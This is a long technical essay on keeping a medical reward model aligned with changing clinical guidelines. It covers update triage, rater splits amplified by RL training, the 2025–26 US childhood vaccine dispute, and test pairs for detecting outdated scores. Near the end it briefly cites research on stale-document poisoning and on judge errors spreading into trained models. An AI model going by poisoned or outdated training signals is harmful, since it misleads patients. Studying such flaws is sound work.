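The drug warning comes first although users rarely ask about it. But with 20 questions a month instead of 40, its priority would drop to 2,000, behind the blood pressure change. The weights are too rough to justify that order, so the rule needs an exception for any change that could prevent death or permanent injury. Such a change gets a review within days, however few people ask. The formula leaves out the number of linked preference pairs, which helps with planning because it indicates how much work a correction will take, but has little to do with urgency.

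### Who decides

The consortium warns that elaborate approval structures can delay a living guideline even after the panel has finished its work. For rapid updates on COVID-19 medicines, NICE planned a committee of about five people, but its quickest timetable still took 12 weeks from spotting a trigger to publishing a positive recommendation, including three weeks for appeals. McFarlane and colleagues found that updates to NICE's COVID-19 guidelines took an average of 29 days from the decision to update to publication. A reward model that follows the published text inherits these delays, in addition to the maintainer's own.

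One named person, with a deputy for absences, should decide whether a change requires new scores. That person needs enough professional knowledge to tell a change of wording from a change of advice. Ideally, they should not be the engineer whose release would be delayed by rescoring.

The register should also record decisions to change nothing. El Mikati and colleagues ask guideline groups to report the outcome of any reassessment and the date up to which they have monitored the evidence. NHMRC similarly advises keeping the date of the last evidence search when a group only updates the supporting text. Without these records, readers can't tell whether a recommendation last edited in 2021 was confirmed last week or forgotten.

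### What publishers announce

Few publishers have a written procedure for telling users about changes. *Guideline organizations’ guidance documents paper 7* (Ghazal, Khabsa and colleagues, 2026) examined the published methods of 133 organizations that produce guidelines. Of these, 107 covered at least one aspect of updating. Only 12% specified a way of highlighting changes, and 5% (about five to seven organizations) specified a way of notifying users. These figures describe written procedures, so they may understate how many organizations do these things in practice. Even so, a maintainer who follows dozens of publishers shouldn't expect to hear from most of them.

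NICE's process for COVID-19 medicines has two further gaps. First, NICE publishes nothing when a review ends in "no update", so readers can't tell from an unchanged page when it was last checked. Second, an update goes ahead automatically if new evidence suggests that a recommended medicine no longer works, but if the evidence favors a medicine that NICE had rejected, the manufacturer must first agree to pay a charge (£125,196 in 2023–24). A rejection can therefore stay in place because nobody paid for a new assessment. A rubric criterion can fairly require an answer to say that NICE does not recommend the medicine, but it shouldn't reward the claim that the medicine doesn't work.

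A guideline's retirement is often harder to notice than its revision. Of the 16 handbooks that HIQA reviewed, only seven covered how to announce, label or archive a retired guideline, and their methods conflict. Germany's association of medical societies removes expired guidelines from its website. The Scottish guideline network removes the text but keeps the title in its list, marked as withdrawn, with the reason. The American College of Physicians considers its guidelines invalid after five years, so one can expire without any visible change. The US Preventive Services Task Force normally keeps the label "active" on a topic it has dropped until at least five years after the original recommendation, so a program that checked only the status label would miss the change.

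As with omitted recommendations, the reason a guideline was retired matters. Most of the reasons the handbooks give are age, replacement, or loss of relevance or priority, but a few handbooks also allow a body to retire a guideline because everyone already follows it. In that case, responses that follow its advice should keep earning credit.

The maintainer has to compare editions directly. This requires saving a dated copy of each guideline when it enters the register, because the publisher may later remove or overwrite it. At each check, the maintainer compares the current text with the saved copy, one recommendation at a time, looking for additions, omissions and edits. The maintainer also has to compare definitions, because a new edition could repeat a sentence about "high-risk infants" word for word while changing the definition of "high-risk" elsewhere.

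Change logs and version numbers help where they exist. The consortium suggests a new whole number when at least one recommendation is new or substantially different, and a new decimal for smaller edits. However, publishers don't share a definition of a major change. Software can do the first comparison of the old and new versions.

### What living methods cost and where they lapse

Living guidelines make a maintainer's work easier while they last, but they take a lot of work to sustain. Australia's Stroke Foundation began moving its guidelines, which have more than 300 recommendations, to living methods in 2017. The project's resources included 108 volunteer clinical experts (Hibbert, 2024, *Can living guidelines be made and if so will they be used*) and government money (Hill, English and colleagues, *Feasibility of national living guideline methods*).

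*Is it possible to make ‘living’ guidelines?* (Wiles, Hibbert and colleagues, 2024) reports on surveys and interviews with the people who produced and used the stroke guidelines. Of 41 developers who answered a question about workload, 23 said the living process had increased it, most often because updates came more frequently. Four said their workload had fallen, and suggested this was because each update was smaller. Developers also wanted the work to be more predictable, and the evaluation names dependence on volunteers as a threat to its future. The evaluation didn't measure financial cost. NICE's charge is an imperfect substitute because it also covers building a new surveillance function.

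About 69% of survey respondents said they trusted the living version more than the earlier static ones. However, only 1% of the people on the mailing list responded, and they were probably more interested in guidelines than most. The team maintaining a reward model's register should expect similarly uneven work, and depending on a few clinicians' spare time would be risky.

Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, had more trouble during the pandemic. De Silva, Turner and McDonald (2025), in *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews*, found 25 reviews that Cochrane had published as living. By June 2023, 13 had never been updated and only four had been updated more than once. Six had announced a fixed update schedule, and one of them kept to it. Twenty were still described as "living", including seven whose latest version was more than a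 year old.

The researchers checked 16 of the reviews against a list of COVID-19 trials kept for the Australian guidelines. Of 241 relevant trials, the reviews had dealt with 118, listed four as awaiting assessment, and missed 119. Slow publication explains part of the gap, since 49 of the missing trials came out after a review was submitted but before it was published. Cochrane published 18 of 19 submissions within three months before October 2021, but none of the next 13 that quickly.

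Six authors, who had worked on 14 of the reviews between them, also described lost funding, the burden of screening search results, and commitment that faded as the emergency passed. Most of the authors believed their conclusions were still right. They may have been, since the missing trials might not contradict the included ones, and some of the treatments had fallen out of use. But the authors had no good way to tell readers this.

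A maintainer should therefore go by the date of a source's last search, not the word "living". The Australian consortium no longer counts a guideline as living after six months without an updated search. After that, the maintainer can treat the source as an ordinary guideline and look for a fresher one. *Extension of the PRISMA 2020 statement for living systematic reviews (PRISMA-LSR)* (Akl, Khabsa and colleagues, 2024) calls for review authors to report a version number, a search schedule, any plan to retire the review, and what changed since the last version, with an explicit statement if nothing did. If they adopt this standard, checking whether a source is current should become easier.

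### Acting on a trial that doesn't hold up

A maintainer who worries about outdated advice can change the scores too soon, because of one early trial. In November 2020, a preprint (a paper posted before peer review) reported that ivermectin, a drug for parasites, greatly reduced deaths from COVID-19. The server withdrew the preprint eight months later over concerns about the data. A reward model updated to match the preprint in the meantime would have trained the policy to recommend a treatment based on unreliable results.

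Ignoring all preprints isn't a good solution either. The Australian consortium cites a high-quality trial of the steroid dexamethasone, whose first report reached doctors sooner because it was released as a preprint. The trial compared 2,104 hospital patients assigned to the drug with 4,321 assigned to usual care. The consortium accepts some preprints, but advises panels to disclose when a recommendation relies on one and to recheck the data after formal publication. Australia's COVID-19 team emailed researchers whose preprints were still unpublished after two months, but stopped because the researchers didn't reply.

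Frequent checking raises the risk of a false alarm, even when all the data are sound. If a treatment has no effect, a single test at the usual 5% level will still find an effect 5% of the time. If a team repeats the test on all the data so far after each of five equal batches, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14%, and with ten batches it is about 19%. A maintainer who acts on the first significant result therefore runs a higher risk of a false alarm than 5%. Statisticians disagree on whether living reviews should correct for this, and Cochrane's scientific committee does not recommend doing so.

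Guideline panels can tolerate some of this risk. Cheyne, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) observe in *What could health technology assessment learn from living clinical practice guidelines?* that panel members are more willing to decide on uncertain evidence when they know they can revisit the decision within weeks or months. Reversing a decision is harder with a reward model, because a policy trained on the wrong scores keeps what it learned until the developer trains it again. Cheyne and colleagues also caution against changing decisions faster than a health system can respond. By the same reasoning, a team that retrains its policy twice a year gains little by revising its scores every month.

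The choice between acting and waiting depends on how likely the new finding is to hold up. Let p be that probability, D the harm from keeping the old advice while waiting if the finding is right, and W the harm from switching if it is wrong. Switching at once does less expected harm only if

p × D > (1 − p) × W, or equivalently p > W / (W + D)

If a mistaken switch would do four times as much harm as waiting, the team should be more than 80% confident before it acts. The harm from waiting lasts only until the issuing body rules, so if a ruling is due soon, the team needs to be more confident to act alone. For most changes, following the issuing body's text is the safer default. While it waits, the team can give credit to answers that state the current advice and accurately describe the new trial as unconfirmed.

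Safety alerts usually justify faster action, since avoiding a drug for a few weeks often does less harm than taking a dangerous one. But suddenly stopping some epilepsy medicines can cause seizures, so after an alert about one of them, the reward model should favor answers that tell patients to call their doctor before they stop.

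## Deciding what to reward when authorities disagree

When one body is clearly in charge of a subject, following its text is a workable default. Often, however, several bodies advise on the same subject and their texts conflict. The maintainer then has to find out why they differ, because one answer may be out of date or both may be reasonable.

### Why authorities disagree

Authorities sometimes disagree because one has reviewed newer evidence than another. In 2016 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended daily low-dose aspirin to prevent a first heart attack or stroke in people aged 50 to 59 at raised risk. Three large trials in 2018 found that extra bleeding offset most or all of the benefit. US cardiology bodies took those trials into account in 2019 and advised only that doctors might consider aspirin for selected patients. The Task Force did not revise its advice until 2022.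 In cases like this, the maintainer can usually follow the body that searched the evidence more recently, after checking that it considered the new trials.

Professional bodies can also interpret the same evidence differently. The lower US threshold for high blood pressure, 130/80, rested partly on a trial called SPRINT, which found that more intensive treatment prevented heart attacks, strokes and deaths. European societies considered the same trial in 2018 and kept 140/90. One of their concerns was that SPRINT often measured blood pressure with the patient alone, which tends to give lower readings than an ordinary clinic visit. Because both sides had considered the trial, checking which guideline is newer would not help a maintainer choose between them.

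Other disagreements come from different values or resources. The health service in England invites women for a mammogram every three years from age 50 to 70. Since 2024 the US Task Force has recommended one every two years from 40 to 74. The American schedule finds some cancers earlier but costs more and produces more false alarms. Researchers can count the false alarms in a trial, but the count can't determine how many are worth accepting for one earlier diagnosis. A good answer therefore depends on whether the woman asking lives in England or the United States.

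The hardest disagreements to handle are about who has the right to set the standard. More evidence doesn't resolve these, and the official text may change several times while courts and governments argue. The dispute over US childhood vaccines is a current example.

### The US childhood vaccine schedule

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the federal schedule of childhood vaccines, with advice from a panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP). In 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. replaced all 17 members of the panel, according to the Reuters report *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026). In December 2025 the new panel voted to delay the first hepatitis B shot for babies whose mothers had tested negative for the virus. For decades the advice had been to vaccinate every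 newborn.

A larger change followed within weeks. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which Kennedy heads, proposed in a December assessment to cut the number of vaccines recommended for all children from 17 to 11. *Trump executive order directs CDC to ‘realign’ childhood vaccine recommendations*, from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease research center at the University of Minnesota, explains that HHS's stated reason was that the United States recommended more childhood vaccines than "peer nations" such as Denmark. The CDC adopted the proposal on January 5, 2026. It moved the other vaccines into narrower categories, such as vaccines for high-risk children or vaccines for parents to discuss with a doctor.

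The American Academy of Pediatrics kept its own, fuller schedule. At least 23 states and Washington, DC, announced that they would follow the Academy instead of the CDC.

The Academy and other medical groups had also sued. On March 16, 2026, Brian Murphy, a federal judge in Boston, blocked the January cut and set aside the new panel's votes, including the one on hepatitis B. He found that the CDC had not followed proper administrative procedures. He also found that Kennedy had appointed "distinctly unqualified" people, breaking a law that requires balanced advisory panels, and he blocked 13 of them from serving. These findings about procedure and appointments don't determine whether 17 or 11 vaccines would be better for children.

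The administration had appealed by May 11, when Techdirt published *Trump Admin Appeals ACIP Court Ruling* (2026), but it challenged only the block on the 13 appointees, not the ruling on the schedule. In June HHS asked the court to move faster. According to CIDRAP's *HHS asks for expedited appeal of court ruling on US vaccine policy*, Kennedy argued that without a working panel nobody could issue new recommendations or review newly approved vaccines before the flu season. Andrew Racine, the Academy's president, replied that the government could appoint a lawful panel and schedule a meeting whenever it liked.

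The appeals court heard the case on October 6. The government's lawyer said Kennedy could not easily rebuild the panel, because the lower court might block any new members too. Some judges had doubts about Murphy's order. Chief Judge David Barron pointed out that Murphy had not explained in the order why the law allowed a block on the appointees. The medical groups' lawyer asked the court to keep the block to protect public health.

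Meanwhile, President Trump signed two executive orders. The first, in May, told the CDC and the panel to review the December assessment and take "any appropriate steps" to bring the schedule into line with it. Jess Steier, a public health scientist whom CIDRAP interviewed, called the order's immediate effect rhetorical, since Murphy's ruling was still in force. Trump signed the second on August 10. Mosbergen (2026), in *What Trump’s Executive Order Could Mean for Childhood Vaccines*, reports that it calls for fewer recommended vaccines, splits up the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) shot, and pressures states to loosen their requirements.

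Trump cited autism as a reason for the August order, according to CBS News' *Trump signs order on childhood vaccination recommendations, citing autism*. Large studies have repeatedly found no link between vaccines and autism. The Academy objected that the order had no scientific backing, made vaccination harder for parents and left children open to preventable diseases, as TPR's *Trump order scales back childhood vaccines, drawing pediatricians’ opposition* (2026) reports. The order also gives a new HHS task force a role in federal recommendations. KFF, a health policy research organization, expects no immediate or sweeping effect, because courts have blocked similar steps and states are increasingly setting their own policies (*The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations*, 2026).

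As of the October hearing, the federal recommendations from before June 2025 were back in place. ACIP had not met since December 2025. It had canceled two meetings and seemed likely to cancel a third, planned for October 21–23. The restored recommendations agree again with the Academy's schedule on most vaccines, even though the administration wants a shorter list.

COVID-19 vaccines need a separate check. Kennedy announced the end of the recommendation for healthy children on May 27, 2025, a few days before the June 2025 baseline. HHS also updated its clinical guidance on COVID-19 vaccines on September 23, 2026, without a panel meeting. CIDRAP's *A vaccine injury initiative, a contested hepatitis B trial* compares the new text with the May 2025 version word for word, and a reward model's maintainer would need to do the same.

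The January schedule was in force for only ten weeks. A maintainer who checked it quarterly might have missed it, or found it in early March and kept rewarding it until June. News summaries are a poor substitute for checking the text. TPR describes the August order as one "to limit the vaccine schedule to 11 immunizations", and a maintainer who updated the scores from that description would have rewarded a schedule that a court had blocked.

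### What happens if the raters decide

If a team doesn't decide how to resolve a conflict between authorities, its raters' preferences will decide for it. Suppose 60% of raters follow guideline A, 40% follow guideline B, and each rater prefers the answer that matches their own guideline. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives A's answer a lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, a small gap that accurately reflects the split among raters.

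Training can turn that small gap into near-unanimity. A common objective for training a policy is to maximize the average score minus β times a measure of how far the policy has drifted from its starting point. With only two possible answers, the best solution is:

odds of A after training = odds of A before training × exp(gap / β)

If the policy starts out giving each answer half the time, the share of A after training depends on β as follows:

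| β (strength of the penalty on drift) | 55% of raters prefer A | 60% of raters prefer A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 55% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 69% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 98% |
| 0.05 | 98% | over 99.9% |

A policy that starts out giving A's and B's answers equally often will reproduce the raters' split only when β, the weight on the KL penalty, is 1. If β is 0.1 and 60% of raters prefer A's answer, the policy ends up giving that answer 98% of the time. Even a policy that started out giving B's answer four times out of five ends up giving A's about 94% of the time. Training often stops before it reaches these percentages, but it gets closer to them the more strongly a team optimizes.

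Group Relative Policy Optimization can add to the problem by making the size of the majority among raters count for less than it should. In its usual form, it subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose eight answers differ only in the guideline they follow, with four following A's and four following B's. If raters favor A, the answers that follow A's guideline get +1 and the others get −1, whether the raters split 95–5 or much more narrowly. In practice, answers also differ in other ways, which weakens the effect but doesn't eliminate it.

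The majority may only reflect whom the team hired. Suppose the 60% are American doctors who all follow a US guideline, and the 40% are British doctors who all follow a UK one. If the team had hired more British doctors, so that 45% of raters preferred A, the policy would give A's answer only about 12% of the time at a β of 0.1. A recruiter could reverse the medical advice without knowing that the guidelines conflicted. Hiring more raters in the same proportions would not help, because it would only make the 60% estimate more precise.

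A pooled figure of 60% can also occur because the question is a close call for every rater, or because some raters haven't heard about a new guideline. To tell these causes apart, the team should record each rater's country and the guideline they applied, and compare groups before fitting the reward model. If raters agree within each group but the groups disagree with each other, the team has to choose a rule for what to reward.

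### Five rules for one question

Suppose a pregnant woman who has tested negative for hepatitis B asks whether her baby needs the vaccine at birth. The table shows which answer each rule would have rewarded in February 2026 and which it would reward under the court's March order.

| Rule | February 2026 | Since March 16, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follow the CDC | Delay the first dose | Vaccinate at birth |
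| Follow the Academy | Vaccinate at birth | Vaccinate at birth |
| Follow the user's state | Vaccinate at birth in states that follow the Academy; delay in states that follow the CDC | Vaccinate at birth, unless the state has a different rule of its own |
| Go by certainty of evidence | Probably vaccinate at birth | Probably vaccinate at birth |
| State the disagreement | Give both positions and the reasons for them | Vaccinate at birth, with a note on the vote that the court set aside |
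| Leave the question out | No reward either way | No reward until the maintainer restores the question |

The CDC and the Academy appear in separate rows because naming one governing authority produces different results depending on the authority.

### Naming one authority

Naming one body for each subject is the easiest rule to apply and to check. The register needs only one source per recommendation, and an outsider can compare the scores with a single text. But the reward model then inherits that body's mistakes, delays and politics. If a team had followed the CDC and trained its policy in February, the policy would have learned to advise delaying the hepatitis B shot. It would have kept giving that advice after March 16 until the team retrained it.

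The Academy's advice was steadier, but the Academy is a party to the lawsuit, so a team that chose it would not be choosing a neutral authority. Its schedule also can't answer every question. For example, federal recommendations affect which vaccines insurers must cover, so the team needs them to judge answers about cost, whichever medical advice it prefers.

The White House applied a similar rule to America.gov, a chatbot it launched on September 29, 2026, which promises answers "only from official government sources". Gounder, an infectious-disease specialist who reports for CBS News, asked it 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, published the next day, she covers what the chatbot got right and wrong, and notes that its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs.

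The test was small, and one physician ran it on a day-old chatbot, not a reward model. But limiting the sources has the same consequence for both. If an agency rewrites a page for political reasons, an answer that follows the page faithfully changes too. A test of such a system therefore needs two marks, one for whether the answer matches the official source and one for whether it is good medical advice. In February 2026, an accurate account of the CDC's hepatitis B advice could have earned full marks on the first and, from a pediatrician who agreed with the Academy, very few on the second.

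A rule about sources also doesn't stop the operator from changing what the system will discuss. According to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), America.gov at first contradicted Trump's false claim that he won the 2020 election. By October 1 it had stopped answering certain political questions, though it still corrected some of his other claims.

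A body can also keep its name while its membership changes or its work stops. Roy (2026), in *US Health Secretary Kennedy Jr. adds eight new members*, reports that Kennedy named eight people in September to the 16-member Preventive Services Task Force, which had not met for a year. A third panel, the National Vaccine Advisory Committee, last met in 2024, according to Roll Call's *Kennedy looks for new members for revamped vaccine committee* (2026). A maintainer who chose a body for its expertise and procedures should check whether it still has them, though all panels eventually replace members and the new ones may give good advice.

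One solution is to name a fallback along with the authority. For example, the team could follow the CDC's schedule unless a court blocks it, and in that case follow the last version the court left in place. In March, that rule would have returned the reward model to rewarding answers that recommend vaccination at birth, without any new medical judgment. It would not have prevented the winter change, because no court had yet ruled.

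### Scoring by the user's location

When countries differ in their values or resources, the natural rule is to reward answers that follow the local standard. The reward model can then favor mammograms every three years for a woman in Leeds and every two for a woman in Chicago. This also matches how professionals work, since a doctor's employer, insurer and regulator all apply local standards. In some fields the law requires it, so an accountant can't adopt another country's standard just because the evidence for it seems stronger.

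The reward model needs the user's location to apply the rule, and users often don't give it. If the question doesn't include a location, an answer should earn credit for asking or for explaining how the advice depends on it. An answer should lose credit for assuming the user is in the US, and a reward model trained mostly on US material is likely to make the same assumption.

Location helped less with the vaccine dispute. In February, the 23 states and Washington, DC, made up 24 of 51 US jurisdictions, so a maintainer would have had to find out the positions of the other 27 and watch all 51 for changes. Following each state's position also makes the reward depend on state politics. If a state adopted advice that most pediatricians considered dangerous, the rule would reward that advice for every child who lived there.

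Choosing which authority to follow by the user's location is safest for questions about what is available, required or paid for. When the question is what is best for a child's health, rewarding different answers in two neighboring states needs further justification, because children in both states respond to a vaccine the same way.

### Weighing the evidence

A team could instead reward the advice backed by the most certain evidence, whoever issued it. This rule doesn't change when a government replaces a committee, and it makes the team look at the reasons for a recommendation. In the vaccine dispute, HHS based its case for a shorter schedule largely on a comparison with other countries. Danish officials chose their schedule for Denmark's diseases, health service and budget, so the schedule alone doesn't establish what would happen to American children who missed a vaccine.

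Still, if a country with good health care recommends fewer vaccines, some of the vaccines it leaves out may bring only a small benefit. The benefit depends on how common each disease is and how reliably the health service finds the children at risk. For a newborn whose mother tested negative for hepatitis B, a dose at birth mainly protects against the risks that testing misses. The test may be wrong, the mother may have caught the virus afterward, or someone else in the household may carry it. Panels that are confident the vaccine works could still disagree about how much protection against those risks is worth.

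Certainty ratings therefore can't settle differences in values, and they don't always settle differences in interpretation. The American and European blood pressure panels would each defend their reading of SPRINT. To choose between them, the developer would have to appraise the evidence independently, in effect becoming a third authority with fewer specialists than the panels and no public consultation. Certainty ratings are more useful in support of another rule. For instance, a rubric could give less credit to a firm answer when the evidence behind it is weak.

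### Rewarding answers that describe the disagreement

When two competent bodies disagree, the most accurate answer often describes both positions. Users can then apply their own values, and if one body later changes its advice, only part of the answer becomes wrong. A reward model can give higher scores to answers that name the bodies, date each recommendation and explain why the recommendations differ.

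This rule can do harm if the criterion is loose. A policy that earns points for saying "experts disagree" may start saying it about questions on which they agree. In the case of the August order, the president and the Academy disagree about vaccines, so a careless criterion could reward an answer that presents a link between vaccines and autism as an open question. An answer can accurately report that the president cited autism and also state that large studies have found no link.

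A criterion that rewards answers for mentioning a disagreement needs checking as often as one that rewards a particular schedule. In February it was correct to tell the pregnant woman that the CDC and the Academy gave conflicting advice on the hepatitis B shot. After March 16, the same answer was wrong about the federal recommendation in force. A good answer today would advise vaccination at birth, and could add that a federal panel voted in December 2025 to delay the dose for babies like hers but that a court has set the vote aside.

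Users also need an answer they can act on. A woman about to give birth gains little from a long account of the litigation, so the reward model should give most of the credit for a clear recommendation with its source and less for a brief summary of the dispute. If there is no good basis for a recommendation, the answer should at least tell her what to ask the doctor before the birth.

### Leaving the question out of training

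A team that can't decide may prefer to leave the question out of training. This avoids pushing the policy toward advice that could be wrong within weeks, and it is easy to undo. If the team retrains its policy twice a year, leaving out hepatitis B questions for the ten weeks from January 5 to March 16 might not have affected any training run.

But as in the peanut example, removing preference pairs doesn't make the reward model's scores neutral, because pairs about other vaccines may still train it to favor early or late doses. To avoid rewarding either side, the team has to remove the questions from the policy's training too. Even then, the policy will answer users who ask, based on what it learned in pretraining and from related questions, so the team will have given up control over the answer.

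Leaving questions out is reasonable for a short time on a narrow topic, if the register gives an end date. It would be a poor way to handle childhood vaccines as a whole, because parents ask about them often, most of the advice isn't in serious scientific dispute, and the legal dispute has already lasted more than a year.

### Setting the rule before the dispute

Knowing why authorities disagree usually narrows the choice of what to reward. If one body has not read the newer trials, the reward model can favor the body that has. If the bodies differ in values or resources, the reward model should favor answers that take the user's location into account. If they interpret the same trials differently, it is usually best to reward describing both views, although a team building a tool for one hospital could reasonably reward following the guideline that the hospital's doctors use.

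When authorities disagree, the maintainer should first separate questions about what an authority says from requests for advice. "What does the CDC recommend?" has a factual answer on any given date, and the reward model should favor that answer even if the team thinks the recommendation is bad. "Should my baby have this vaccine?" asks for advice, so the team needs a governing authority and a fallback. I would not be the right judge of any single dose, but for US childhood vaccines the team can reward the advice on which the Academy and the federal text in force agree, and send any vaccine on which they differ to the pediatric lead.

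The team should write down its rule for choosing between authorities before it knows which answer the rule will produce. If it chooses during a dispute, it can pick whichever body gives the advice it already prefers, and outsiders will have reason to suspect that it did. Publishing the rule lets users see whose advice the system favors, which matters most to those who would have chosen differently.

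The register entry for a disputed recommendation should also list the events that would reopen it. For hepatitis B, these include a ruling from the appeals court, a meeting of a rebuilt ACIP, a recommendation from the new HHS task force and a new CDC memo. A ruling for the government would let Kennedy rebuild ACIP, which could then vote on hepatitis B again. It would not bring back the January schedule, because the administration didn't appeal that part of Murphy's order.

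## Testing whether a reward model still applies the old standard

Once a team has chosen the text that governs a recommendation, it can check whether the reward model's scores agree with that text. The team has the model score two answers to the same question, one following the old edition and one following the new, and compares the scores. This test is needed because accuracy on the original preference pairs can't reveal outdated scores.

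### From two editions to a pair of answers

The procedure has five steps:

1. Compare the two editions and list every difference that would change what a practitioner does.
2. For each difference, write a case in which the old and new editions lead to different advice.
3. Write one answer that follows each edition, and keep the two alike in everything else.
4. Have the reward model score both answers, and record the gap.
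5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for advice that hasn't changed, with a wrong answer in place of the outdated one.

*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google researchers, automates the first two steps for medicine. It uses BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for doctors with a separate article on each condition. The researchers had a language model compare the December 2025 and September 2026 versions of the US articles and list changes to such things as first-line drugs, dose limits and treatment thresholds. They told it to ignore rewording, renumbered references and different names for the same drug. In a second pass, the model dropped a proposed change if another part of the article already gave the same advice, or if a doctor would do the same thing under either version.

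BMJ had revised 283 US articles between those dates, but only 140 of them, about half, contained a substantive change in clinical advice. A new revision date was therefore not a reliable sign that the advice had changed. The researchers generated 630 cases from the 140 articles.

One of their cases shows how to write a question whose correct answer depends on the change. In 2025, US cardiology bodies changed their advice on when to start medication for mildly raised blood pressure (130–139/80–89). They lowered the threshold from a 10% ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease to 7.5% and replaced the risk calculator. The patient is a 57-year-old man whose risk is 8.4% on the new calculator and 8.1% on the old one. Both figures fall between the two thresholds, so whichever calculator the doctor uses, the old advice is to change his lifestyle only and the new advice is to add medication. A man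 with a risk of 5% or 12% would get the same advice under both standards, so his case would be a good control but couldn't reveal outdated scores.

The case doesn't mention that the guideline changed, because that would be a hint. Its reference answer lists both the current recommendation and the superseded one, so a tester would only have to write an answer based on each. BMJ's license prevents Google from releasing the cases, but the paper includes the prompts, and a team could use them on the dated copies in its own register. Clinicians didn't check Google's cases individually. A team with a few dozen cases should have a professional read all of them, because a case that allows either answer will produce a misleading result.

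### The peanut test

For peanut, the two editions are the Academy's 2000 statement and the expert panel's 2017 addendum. They define "high risk" differently, so the baby in the test case must be high-risk under both definitions, such as one with severe eczema and two parents with allergies. The question could be: "My daughter is five months old and has severe eczema. Her father and I both have allergies. She's doing well on oatmeal and pureed carrots. When can she have peanut?"

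The answer that follows the 2000 advice might read: "Your daughter is at high risk of peanut allergy, so keep peanut out of her diet until she is three. Ask her doctor about testing before the first taste, and don't give her whole nuts." In the answer that follows the 2017 advice, "start her on peanut foods now, at five months old" replaces "keep peanut out of her diet until she is three". Both phrases are ten words long, and the rest of the answer is identical. The reward model from the 2001 example would probably score the old answer about 2.9 points higher.

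This pair tests one recommendation for one kind of patient. A few related questions can show how far the problem extends and whether an attempt to fix it overcorrected.

| Question | Answer that should score higher | What the opposite result suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When can a baby with severe eczema have peanut? | Start at 4 to 6 months, and ask about testing first | The model still applies the old advice |
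| When can a baby with two allergic parents, but no eczema or egg allergy, have peanut? | No need to wait until three | The model still applies the old definition of "high risk" |
| When can a high-risk baby have egg? | No need to wait until two | The preference for delay extends to other foods |
| A skin test for peanut caused a large reaction. Can we start peanut at home? | See the specialist first | A correction went too far |
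| Can a six-month-old have honey? | Not before age one | A correction went too far |
| What did the Academy advise for high-risk infants in 2004? | Wait until three | The model penalizes the old advice even as history |

The honey question is a control. Honey can cause botulism in babies, and the advice to wait until age one has not changed. A reward model retrained on hundreds of pairs favoring early peanut might start to favor introducing any food early, and a test made up only of changed advice would miss this.

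After a reversal, the new advice should score higher than the old, but other kinds of change call for different results. After a withdrawal such as the Academy's in 2008, the old advice and its opposite should score about the same. When a drug is newly accepted as an alternative to an established one, answers recommending either drug should score about the same, and both should score higher than an answer recommending a drug that doesn't work. When the strength of a recommendation changes, the test needs two answers that differ only in how firmly they give the advice.

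The team can use the control pairs to decide what counts as "about the same". If a right answer usually beats a plainly wrong one by 4 points, a gap of 0.3 is close to a tie and a gap of 2.9 isn't. With a rubric, the team should also record the points before clipping. Otherwise, two answers with −2 and −8 points would both score 0 and look like a tie.

### Separating the advice from the style

Many reward models give higher scores to longer or more polished answers. If the new answer is longer than the old one, it may score higher for that reason alone. Keeping the two answers nearly identical, as in the peanut pair, avoids most of this problem. But real answers from a policy vary in length and style, so it's also worth measuring how much the advice affects the score compared with length.

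One way is to write a short and a long version of each answer and compare them crosswise. In this invented example, the long new answer beats the short old one by 1.5 points, but the short new answer loses to the long old one by 0.5. If the advice and the length contribute separately to the score, then

effect of the advice = (1.5 + (−0.5)) / 2 = 0.5

effect of the length = (1.5 − (−0.5)) / 2 = 1.0

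This reward model scores current advice higher than outdated advice, but length affects the score twice as much, so a policy could earn a higher score with a long outdated answer than with a short correct one. A test that used only pairs of answers matched for length would have missed this problem.

Bergamaschi and colleagues ran a similar check on their autorater, the language model that graded the answers in their study. They rewrote 200 treatment plans to be about 15% shorter or more than twice as long, without changing the clinical content. The autorater gave 97% of the shorter plans and 96% of the longer ones the same grade as before. A reward model trained on preference pairs may well do worse, because it doesn't have the detailed reference answer that the autorater compared each plan with.

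Style can also interfere with new knowledge during training. In *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), a model learned new facts from text, then trained directly on preference pairs, most of which differed only in style. With the standard method, preference training made the model less likely to give facts it had just learned, and its overall score fell to 0.738, below its score before that training. A modified method that accounted for the style differences reached 0.982. The experiment is only indirect evidence about reward models because it didn't use a separate one, but it's a good reason not to reuse badly matched test pairs as training data.

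### How many pairs, and which ones

A small test can miss a problem. If a reward model passes on all 20 changed recommendations in a random sample, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% takes about 60 recommendations with no failures. Ten versions of the peanut question count as one recommendation here, because they are likely to pass or fail together. The team should decide how many failures to accept as part of the release decision.

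The sample should also include changes made after the team collected its preference labels and, for a judge, after the language model's training data ends. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 dated reversals in medicine, law, software and the rules of online platforms. The 12 language models they tested all scored at or near 100% on medical reversals that predated the models' training by years. On recent ones, accuracy dropped to 61% for the smallest Qwen model, 76% for GPT-4o and 87% for Claude Opus 4.5. Some of the recent questions may have been harder. Still, the peanut reversal is now old and famous, and a judge that gets it right could easily fail on a guideline from last spring.

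Failures are more serious when they cluster in one category. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", using language-model judges as the reward in 814 training runs. When a judge rewarded one incorrect answer, the trained model memorized it for that question, but the error rarely spread to new questions. A judge's errors across a whole category did spread. One judge rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. The resulting model refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known, including ones that never appeared in training. Its overall accuracy and its rate of saying "I don't know" did not reveal this.

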